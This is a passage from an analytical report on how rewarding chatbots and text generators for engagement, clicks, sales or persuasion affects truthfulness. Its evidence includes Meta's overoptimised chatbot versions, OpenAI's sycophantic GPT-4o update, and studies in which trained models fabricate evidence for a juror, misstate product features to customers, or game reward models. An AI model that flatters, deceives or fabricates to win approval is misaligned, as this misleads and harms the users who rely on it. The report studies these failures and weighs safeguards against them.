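Version 12 was clearly overoptimised against a score. Before each release, Meta calculated a *win rate*, the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. For version 12, the win rate was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% (margin of error 2.7 points) and breadth did not change.

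Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had fitted the generator to the reward model's errors on user traffic. That traffic also supplied much of the reward model's data. A real improvement should have carried over to the internal prompts. The high win rate was weaker evidence of a problem, because version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and still produced the largest gain in breadth. Meta nevertheless adopted a limit on win rates after version 12.

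With the goodbyes, the heart model predicted hearts well, but hearts were a poor guide to helpfulness. Version 12 failed differently because its score stopped predicting even the engagement it was meant to raise, and an A/B test was enough to show this.

Old data can make such failures more likely. A reward model trained on comparisons up to mid-October 2024 picked the winner in only 55.7% of comparisons from the next batch, a month later. For comparisons made during live chats with annotators, its accuracy was 51.0%, close to guessing. Adding the new batch to the training data raised these figures to 72.5% and 62.8%.

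#### Emojis, mathematics and instructions

Nie and colleagues report a spike in emojis in versions 11 and 12, which they corrected by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. Their full results do not show this spike. Emojis appeared in 15.9% of replies in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12, down from 26.1% in version 7. The reported spike and the full results may be based on different test prompts.

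A separate experiment gives better evidence of how emojis spread. The researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the model could not reward their use. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns.

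Reranking could have a similar effect without any training. Each reply the chatbot serves becomes part of the conversation that the generator continues, so if the reward model scores emojis or flattery highly, the next set of candidates may contain more of them. Over a long conversation, replies could therefore drift further than the limit on how much selection can change a single reply. Nie and colleagues did not test reranking, so the size of this effect is unknown.

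Version 7, the first public one, did worse than Meta's standard Llama 3 model of the same size on most tests of general ability. It scored 50.5% against 68.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 66.6% against 86.0% on MBPP, a test of simple programming. The gap was smaller on general knowledge, where it scored 79.5% against 83.6%.

Higher engagement does not by itself explain these losses. The MATH score rose along with engagement, from 35.4% in version 2 to 58.7% in version 14. The programming score did not recover and had fallen to 55.8% by version 14. Each version combined new data, several kinds of training and different rewards, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the losses.

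Other qualities improved. The score on a general test of following instructions rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, and unnecessary refusals on internal prompts fell from 19.6% to 14.6% over the whole project. Annotators had marked and rewritten replies that broke instructions, so these gains reflect that direct work as well as the pursuit of engagement.

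#### Why Meta did not train directly on reactions

Nie and colleagues found that models of user reactions were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reaction model scores long answers higher than useful questions. They also give it at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the model scores flattery higher too. Both biases would affect reranking, because the candidates may include a question, an answer and a flattering reply.

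Some other biases matter less when a system only reranks. Thumbs-ups are more common in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a reward model can predict them from the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. It can also rely on how satisfied the user already seemed. But all the candidates in a reranking system answer the same message, so an error that depends only on the conversation so far raises or lowers their scores together and doesn't change their order.

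A reward model can look better than it is when it is tested on replies from different conversations. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions scored a reply that received a heart above one that did not about 85% of the time, but the replies came from different conversations, some far more likely to attract hearts than others. The figure therefore does not measure how well the model would choose among four candidate replies to the same message.

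### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the company thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has not published a test that separates the effect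 of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The results were positive, as were those of most offline tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

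The A/B test may well have measured accurately what users liked. But OpenAI had no measure that would get worse when the chatbot endorsed a false belief or a bad plan, so a larger test would have made the company more confident without detecting those replies.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. How often users return may not be a safe measure of that satisfaction. According to The Decoder, which summarised reporting by The New York Times, a version known internally as HH did best in the April tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that HH was too sycophantic. If this account is right, return visits favoured the same fault as the thumbs-up ratings.

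OpenAI defends return visits as a sign of usefulness. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A spokesperson quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* gave the same reason for tracking returns. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

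Retention is some evidence that replies serve users, since people do abandon tools that fail them. A single provocative reply can also prolong a conversation more easily than it can raise retention. But people also return for reassurance, company or agreement, and a return visit doesn't show why they came back.

### Engagement and what people say they value

Few studies ask chatbot users whether they value the replies that a reward model selects. Studies of social media offer better evidence, because platforms rank posts by predicted engagement much as a reranker ranks candidate replies. But people wrote those posts, so the studies test the effects of selecting for engagement, not how that selection affects generated text.

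Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter's ranking with 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten posts Twitter would have shown first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

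Users rated the posts that Twitter had chosen slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The chosen posts expressed more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform.

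Engagement therefore matched stated preferences on average but conflicted with them on politics. A company that asked only for an overall rating would have seen a small improvement and missed the conflict. This is a reason to check a chatbot's emotional and personal conversations separately from requests for recipes or code.

Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods, found a sharper conflict between taps and purchases. *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering*, by Watanabe, Shido and colleagues, reports three live tests of reranking shop items on the app's home page, each with more than two million users per group. Ranking by predicted taps raised the tap rate by 5.1%, but purchases credited to that part of the page fell by 12.6%. The reranker had promoted expensive items and items in poor condition, which people opened but did not buy.

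The team then gave the reranker information from the items' pictures and descriptions. It predicted taps more accurately and the tap rate rose by 9.2%, but purchases fell by 18.6%, so better prediction of taps had done more harm. A third version, trained on labels that ranged from a brief look to a purchase, raised taps by 17.6% and purchases by 19.2% compared with no reranking. It also had better candidates to rank, so the new labels do not explain the whole gain.

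Purchases are a stronger sign of interest than taps because they cost the user money. Replying to a chatbot or tapping a heart takes almost no effort. Mercari first used taps because they were about 24 times as common as purchases in its data.

Asking people directly also has problems. When Milli and colleagues reranked the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. But most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. The posts users preferred were more comfortable to read, but may not have been fairer or more accurate. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so a larger pool might give a different result.

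Some users also preferred GPT-4o to its successors. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested against OpenAI's plan to retire the model in February 2026, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI put GPT-4o's daily users at 0.1% of the total, or perhaps 100,000 people. They were a small, self-selected group, and the version they defended may not have been the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Still, their attachment shows that surveys, like thumbs-ups, can favour an agreeable chatbot.

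The closest evidence on chatbots is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions. Examples include confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy and scripting every message in a romantic relationship. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common type, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

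In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had more thumbs-ups than average. This does not prove that users preferred the risky replies to safer ones, because the study did not show them alternatives. People who bring emotional problems to a chatbot may also rate it more generously whatever it says. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour risky replies, because the training data would pair them with approval.

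Users' later regret was not a reliable check on their ratings. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote that the words did not feel like their own, or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude endorsed expressed no regret and kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they will have missed some cases.

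They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with the greater risk of these harms. Replacing users' reactions with a more general standard of quality would therefore not be enough to prevent these harms.

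## Does selecting for clicks, sales or persuasion make text less truthful?

Training a generator to win clicks, sales or agreement usually makes its text less truthful, but the effect ranges from a few extra false claims per thousand texts to false claims in most replies. The largest effects appeared where a false claim was the easiest way to please the audience and the generator already made such claims fairly often before this training. None of the experiments below served the best of several candidates from an unchanged generator, so they are better evidence of what these rewards favour than of how much harm reranking does.

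### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou had language models write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people and chose between two messages on behalf of each person. Each person had a short biography, and some of the biographies were of film characters.

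El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two methods. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience chose. The second method, which they call text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages. GPT-4o then checked for faults in the texts each model wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the share of texts with each fault.

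| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Invented figures in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
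| Invented figures in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Faults became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Invented figures in Llama's posts were the exception, becoming rarer under both methods. Qwen's posts had the largest relative increase, 189%, but even after training they contained invented figures less often than Llama's did.

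Most of the changes involve few texts, since one percentage point is about ten texts. The 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's pitches is about three extra pitches out of 1,024. If each text is treated as an independent draw, only three of the 20 changes are statistically significant at the 95% level: the two increases in invented figures in Qwen's posts and the decrease in Llama's posts under text feedback. The consistent direction of the other changes is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than 18 separate results would be, because both methods start from the same model and learn from the same kind of winning messages.

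#### Mismatched figures in the abstract

The abstract of El and Zou's paper pairs each competitive gain with a rise in harm, but two of the three pairings combine results from different models or training methods. The paper's ICML 2026 listing repeats these pairings.

- **Sales.** The 6.3% gain comes from Llama trained on winners, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9%.
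- **Elections.** The 4.9% gain comes from Llama with text feedback. The 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen trained on winners, which gained 2.4%.
- **Social media.** All the figures come from Qwen with text feedback.

Correct pairings would not make every result look milder. Disinformation in the winning Llama model's speeches rose by 26.2%, more than the abstract reports, and populism rose by 8.5%. The gains measure how often the trained model's message beat the untrained model's, not increases in sales or votes. A gain of 6.3% means that the trained model's message won 56.3% of the contests instead of half.

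Training Qwen on winning sales pitches raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model's pitches won only 50.1% of contests. This result doesn't fit the idea that models gain sales by becoming less truthful. The increase in misrepresentation is about five pitches and may be due to chance.

#### The judge and the audience

GPT-4o's instructions defined the faults narrowly. It counted a speech or post as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. When an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and a trained model wrote 80, that counted, but an invented motive for the bombing would not. For sales pitches, GPT-4o judged whether the text recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive business practices. This tests only indirectly for false product claims, such as a trained model's statement that a watch case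 was silicone when the description named no material. The true rate of false claims could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 20 texts for each type of fault. GPT-4o missed two of the ten pitches that people labeled as misrepresentation and four of the ten posts that they labeled as encouraging unsafe acts. It wrongly flagged none of the ten acceptable texts in either group, but that sample is too small to rule out a low rate of false alarms. Even a low rate matters when faults are rare. If GPT-4o flags 2% of pitches and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, about half of its flags are mistakes. Such mistakes would affect texts from before and after training alike, so they probably add more noise than bias to the comparison.

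The choice of audience affected the results more. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Invented figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Invented figures in posts rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

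A test with people supports the claim that the gains are real. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. People chose the one from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The result is less certain than the published p-value of 0.00016 would suggest, because the calculation treats the choices as independent even though the same people made many of them. The test measured which pitch people preferred, not whether it misled them. Real customers can look up a product or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that people who check claims might penalise invented ones.

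### Training a model to win over a juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. A language model argued for conviction as the prosecutor, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror. After each of three rounds, the juror model gave a probability that it would convict. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for the rise in this probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

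The average rise with a sceptical juror, who began at 10%, grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for the four-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the eight-billion-parameter one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also used over 25% more kinds of forbidden tactic per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror to change their mind. Fabrication also increased when the same models played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

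After training, the smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical juror, who was harder to persuade. Selecting for sales might therefore encourage false claims most when a product is hard to sell, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

#### Why fabrication increased

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 exchanges produced under several kinds of prompt to find out which tactics earned a higher reward, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between prompts and models. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of conviction. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with a higher probability. The reward was not based on honesty, so training could increase whichever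 tactics worked and were easiest to find.

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. One flagged claim, from an 1804 murder trial connected with a ghost scare, was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. They asked models from different stages of training whether such claims were true, either as a plain question or in the middle of the trial.

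The answers suggested two causes, deception and mistaken belief. When asked, models labelled some fabrications as false but accepted others as true. Later in training, the fabrications became more obvious, yet the models became worse at recognising any given set of them. They also made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. A company therefore can't assume that a model trained to persuade will reliably check its own claims.

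#### Changes that helped both persuasion and honesty

Before reinforcement learning, adding a list of permitted and forbidden tactics to the prompt reduced forbidden tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning with this prompt on 614 clean exchanges written by GPT-5.4-mini reduced them by 45% and 16%, respectively. Much of this benefit disappeared once the models trained on the juror's response alone. In some cases, a model correctly named the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument.

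A penalty in the reward had a more lasting effect. Each forbidden tactic lowered the prosecutor's reward by 0.3, so using three cancelled the most it could gain from a sceptical juror. After 200 training steps with the penalty, the models used 57% and 55% fewer forbidden tactics. Their effect on the juror rose by 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% without the penalty.

Combining the list of tactics, the clean examples and the penalty gave the best results. Forbidden tactics fell by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, while the models' effect on the juror rose by 31% and 49%, respectively. Both models became more persuasive and more honest than before training, with a balance between persuasiveness and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

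However, the penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced fabrication and distortion, the tactics that matter most for truthfulness. The same model played the juror, identified forbidden tactics for the penalty and measured the final result. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from fabrications that this model fails to detect.

Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications made it nearly perfect at spotting them, but it used forbidden tactics about as often as before. The model was still rewarded for persuasion by any means, and nothing in the reward encouraged it to use its new ability.

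### When the honest answer disappoints the customer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest loss of truthfulness, in a simulated shop where assistants help customers choose between three products. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. Each customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and would be happiest with the cheapest product that has it. The researchers varied whether the assistant was told that the product had the feature, told that it lacked the feature, or told nothing about it.

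The study compared Llama-3-8B before and after training it with reinforcement learning on ratings of immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information does not mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
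| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

The trained assistant still answered fairly accurately when the researchers asked about the same facts in multiple-choice questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that training weakened the link between what the model represents as true and what it tells the customer, but left its representation of the facts mostly intact. In the courtroom experiment, by contrast, training also made models worse at recognising fabrications. The two studies used different models and tests, so either effect could occur in a commercial system.

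After training, the assistant also more often made statements that were true but misleading, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. A fact-checker that looks at one sentence at a time would miss these statements. The estimated harm to the customer's choice from each one nearly doubled after training, and became larger than the harm from an unsupported claim.

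The researchers designed the shop so that honesty and satisfaction would conflict, and customers gave their ratings before they could discover that a product lacked the feature. On a broader set of 2,400 requests to 100 kinds of assistant, the same training increased empty, vague, misleading and unsupported language by about 8% to 10% each. The model o3-mini labelled these faults. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges often disagreed with one another. The shop results on false claims are more reliable because the researchers controlled the facts about each product.

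### Votes on Reddit

Reddit users vote comments up or down, which measures popularity without involving a product for sale. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a small reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. The model predicted whether a comment would score at least 40% as many points as the comment it replied to, and was right 71% of the time. They then used this reward model to train six language models with reinforcement learning.

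The researchers measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Scores fell for all six models when they were trained on ordinary chat conversations. This training included no Reddit text, so the reward probably caused the drop, rather than exposure to Reddit's errors. The result is therefore relevant to reranking, where the reward model is also the only thing that changes.

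The paper's abstract reports that factuality fell in every condition, but the results include exceptions. When the models trained on Reddit conversations, factuality scores fell for three models and rose for three others, all from the Pythia family. The Pythia models were weak to begin with, scoring no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The size of the decline is also hard to interpret. The TruthfulQA scores are negative numbers, such as −23.0 for Llama before training and −36.2 after it, which suggests they are log-probabilities of correct answers. If so, training may have lowered the scores partly by making the wording of all the reference answers less likely, including the false ones. MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point on ordinary chat, so the models had not forgotten many facts.

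Rewarding popularity did not make the text worse in every way. After training on ordinary chat, five of the six models wrote less toxic text, so a company that checked only for offensive language could have concluded that the reward was safe.

### Sensational headlines

The study of headlines in *From What Works to Why It Works* used real clicks that the American website Upworthy collected between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for an article and compared them in an A/B test. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, describes the standard way of learning from such tests, direct preference optimisation, which trains the generator on pairs of headlines to make the winner more likely and the loser less likely, without a separate reward model.

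This training made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The A/B test results used in training show which headline won but not why. If "shocking" appears slightly more often in winning headlines, the generator can learn to use it for any article, even one that contains nothing shocking.

Chance makes this worse. Many of the "winners" in such data were probably lucky, which makes it harder to learn why headlines succeed. In Sudhir's example, two headlines about the death penalty had click-through rates of 0.63% and 0.87%, so the second rate was 38% higher. The headlines got only 19 and 26 clicks, and two equally good headlines would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The test was not unusually small, since each version in Upworthy's tests had about 3,600 views on average, according to the figures in *LOLA* (2024).

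The study's alternative gives the generator explanations as well as test results. A language model processes small batches of tests and proposes reasons why some headlines win, such as a focus on one person or a detail that matters to the audience. The system keeps the combination of reasons that most improves headlines across the training data and adds them to the generator's input during fine-tuning.

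*From What Works to Why It Works* reports that human evaluators preferred the headlines from this method 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5%. Presumably, they had no preference the rest of the time. The method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration and kept a wider vocabulary, although it did not target these directly. Its advantage was largest when there were few A/B tests to learn from. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve all the measures at once, although another paper, *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), builds such a penalty into the writing process.

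The improvement in human preference is modest, and the other measures concern style, which does not show whether a headline describes its article accurately. One of the study's examples of a useful explanation is the curiosity gap, in which a headline holds back something the reader wants to know. Such headlines may contain no false statements, but people who do not click learn less from them.

### What paid writers leave out

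*The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (Serra-Garcia, 2025) measured this loss of information directly in an experiment with professional writers. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelancers to summarise research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate for the public. Each writer could earn a $5 bonus. One group earned it if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, another if a reader chose to read more, and the third if a reader thought the summary would be widely shared.

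Writers paid for attention did not make more false statements about the research. Coders found between 0.35 and 0.39 inaccurate statements per summary, whether writers were paid to inform, for clicks or for sharing. Writers paid to inform made an average of 4.3 accurate statements per summary, 0.6 more than those paid for clicks and 0.8 more than those paid for sharing. The writers paid for clicks or sharing instead added material that was not in the sources, often to make the research seem relevant to the reader. There was weaker evidence that writers paid for sharing also drew more unjustified conclusions, such as advising readers to change their diet because of a correlation.

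Serra-Garcia then tested what readers learned. Summaries written for clicks raised the click rate from 20% to 25%, and those written for sharing raised it to 24%. But among people who read only the summary, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 57% by 5.5 percentage points for summaries written for clicks and by 6.8 points for those written for sharing. Readers of the summaries written for clicks were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the studies had only suggested.

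People who clicked learned much more, because they then read one or two pages about the research, and this made up for part of the loss. Across all readers, with the text in front of them, correct answers fell by 2.8 points for the summaries written for clicks and by 6.2 points for those written for sharing. The overall effect of a headline or subject line therefore depends on how many people click and what they find when they do. Most people who see one never click, so they learn only what is in the headline or subject line itself.

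GPT-3.5 wrote another 360 summaries under similar instructions, and the effects were similar but smaller. Asking for attention-grabbing text reduced the number of accurate statements, but the model rarely added outside material. This experiment used only prompting, without any training or selection.

The writers may have been unusually careful, since they knew they were taking part in a study and most of the topics concerned health. They also wrote each summary once and could not learn from the response. A model in training gets thousands of rounds of feedback, which can reinforce made-up claims if they are rewarded. This difference may explain why the trained models in the shop and courtroom settings invented information, while the writers mostly just omitted it.

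### Could reranking do as much damage?

Reranking can make the generator's existing falsehoods more common, but it cannot add new ones. If a share p of candidates is false, best-of-4 reranking serves a false text at most 1 − (1 − p)^4 of the time.

The table compares this limit with what training did. If false claims are concentrated in a few requests, the limit is lower.

| False or misleading text | Before training | After training | Limit for best-of-4 |
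|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures in Qwen's posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 6.5% |
| Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% | 8.8% |
| False claim that a product has a feature it lacks | 11.8% | 67.9% | 39.5% |
| Claim about a feature the information does not mention | 20.9% | 84.5% | 60.9% |

Reranking could produce increases as large as any that El and Zou found, so their use of training is not a reason to dismiss their results. In the shop, training raised the share of false claims about missing features well beyond what best-of-4 could, but a best-of-4 reranker that strongly favoured pleasing answers could still more than triple that share. With ten candidates, the highest possible share would exceed the 67.9% that training produced.

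Real reward models will usually fall short of these limits. Wei and colleagues' analysis of 8,800 exchanges is the best evidence on how much more persuasive false arguments are before any training on the juror's response. For the same case and prompt, arguments containing false information tended to persuade the juror more, so choosing the most persuasive argument would tend to select fabrications. But honest arguments were sometimes as effective, and the juror was a language model, whereas a customer might recognise the false information.

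Kuaishou held back from reinforcement learning partly because of invented content, so companies have reason to take the risk seriously outside simulations too. But none of these studies counted false claims before and after selection in a live test. El and Zou's data could provide a first estimate with little extra work. For each product, candidate and article in the training set, their simulated audience chose between messages from the same generator. Counting how often it chose the less truthful message would directly measure the effect of best-of-2 selection, but El and Zou do not report this number.

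## Is reranking safer than training on the same reward?

Reranking is safer than training when the company draws few candidates and doesn't train on the selected texts, because choosing among few candidates limits how much more common any fault can become. The advantage shrinks as the number of candidates grows, and most of it disappears once the selected texts are used to train the next generator. Kuaishou, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu have published live results from selection or training, but none compared the two methods on the same reward model and counted false claims.

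### What selection limits and what it doesn't

A reranker that picks one of n candidates can make a text at most n times as common as before. With four candidates, an invented discount that appears in one text in a thousand can appear in at most four in a thousand after reranking, however the reward model scores it. Training has no such limit, and in the simulated shop it raised the rate of false claims about missing features well beyond what best-of-4 selection could have reached.

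A company can undo training by going back to an earlier generator, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so being able to switch off a reranker is a smaller advantage than it seems.

The limit gives little protection when n is large. With 1,000 candidates, the invented discount could appear in 63% of the texts served. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, praises best-of-n for being simple and needing no extra training, but warns that picking the top scorer can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed.

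Training on the winners has a similar effect to raising n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that taking the best of n texts, each of which was already the best of n, is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original generator. Suppose 1% of texts contain a false claim, the reward model always ranks those texts first, and each new generator perfectly imitates the best-of-4 winners of the last one. The share of texts with a false claim would rise to 3.9% after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. A company could start this process unintentionally by fine-tuning its next generator on logs of the texts it served.

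### Why Kuaishou kept selection

Kuaishou has decided for now not to train its notification generator on the reward model's preferences. Bie and colleagues explain that idols' names and specific numbers strongly increase clicks. A generator trained on such a reward can learn to add names and numbers whether or not they match the video. Kuaishou considers invented facts unacceptable in notifications, so it still selects among generated candidates and plans to add content checks before it revisits reinforcement learning.

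This reasoning fits the results from the simulated shop and courtroom, where training made false claims much more common. But Bie and colleagues don't report how often the trained versions invented details, or how often the selected notifications contain them. Their reward model could also score a notification with an invented celebrity higher than an accurate one. Selection only keeps the generator from learning to write more such notifications.

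Clicks had already influenced Kuaishou's generator, because its fine-tuning on past notifications gave more weight to those with higher click-through rates. Under the published weighting formula, among notifications with at least 10,000 views, one with a click-through rate of 10% counted about twice as much as one with a rate of 1%. Fine-tuning this way is probably less risky than reinforcement learning, because Kuaishou had already sent these texts to users and removed those that many viewers disliked. But if Kuaishou repeats the fine-tuning with newer notifications, the training data will include texts that the reward model selected.

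### Companies that trained on the metric

Meta chose training for its Text Generation tool, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting model, AdLlama, which has seven billion parameters. Meta trained the reward model on about seven million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, and it picked the ad with more clicks about 57% of the time. Noisy labels probably explain part of this low accuracy. Meta required only 2,000 views per text. At a typical click-through rate of 3%, that minimum gives about 60 clicks, so the click counts of two equally good texts would often differ by 18% or more by chance.

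In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers in 2024, Meta compared AdLlama with a model trained only to imitate curated ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%, p = 0.0296), though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

Some of the gain may have come from selection. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use, and Meta's delivery system then favoured the versions that performed best. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, which gave the delivery system more to choose from. Meta did not test the obvious alternative of ranking the imitation model's suggestions with the same reward model.

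The paper reports no measure of accuracy or complaints, but it does report that the text became irrelevant or repetitive when training went on too long, even though the reward model's scores could still rise. Meta therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to help choose which version to release. Advertisers, who know their own products, also reviewed the suggestions before using them, but they may not object to flattering exaggeration.

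Alibaba trained a model to write product titles for its shopping platform. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, first generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and tested them on real shoppers. They then paired each title that beat the human-written one with that human-written title, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. They gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in clicks, and to pairs where the winning title also won in a parallel test group.

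The researchers compared several methods in two-week tests on a million other products.

| How the model wrote titles | Click-through rate compared with human-written titles |
|---|---|
| From a simple prompt | −9.83% |
| By imitating a successful title for a similar product | −0.6% |
| After fine-tuning on each product's best-performing title | +0.92% |
| After training on unweighted pairs | +3.48% |
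| After training on weighted pairs | +4.76% |

The gain from the final method was smaller across the whole platform, at 1.11% in clicks and 1.02% in revenue per thousand views. Alibaba instructed the model not to invent prices, promotions or endorsements, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether it did, or give figures on complaints. In one of their examples, the trained model's title for a heated knee massager includes a promise of bonus herbal pads that is not in the human-written title. The pads may have been in the product information, but the paper doesn't show it.

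In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) at Baidu trained a model to write search advertisements and measured the quality of the text. They rewarded the model for predicted conversions, meaning the chance that someone who sees an ad will click on it and then take the action the advertiser wants. They repeated the training with different combinations of rewards, always including rewards for suitable length and format. Their semantic quality score covers correctness, relevance and compliance.

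| Additional rewards | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity score | Semantic quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Conversions and diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Conversions, diversity and semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |

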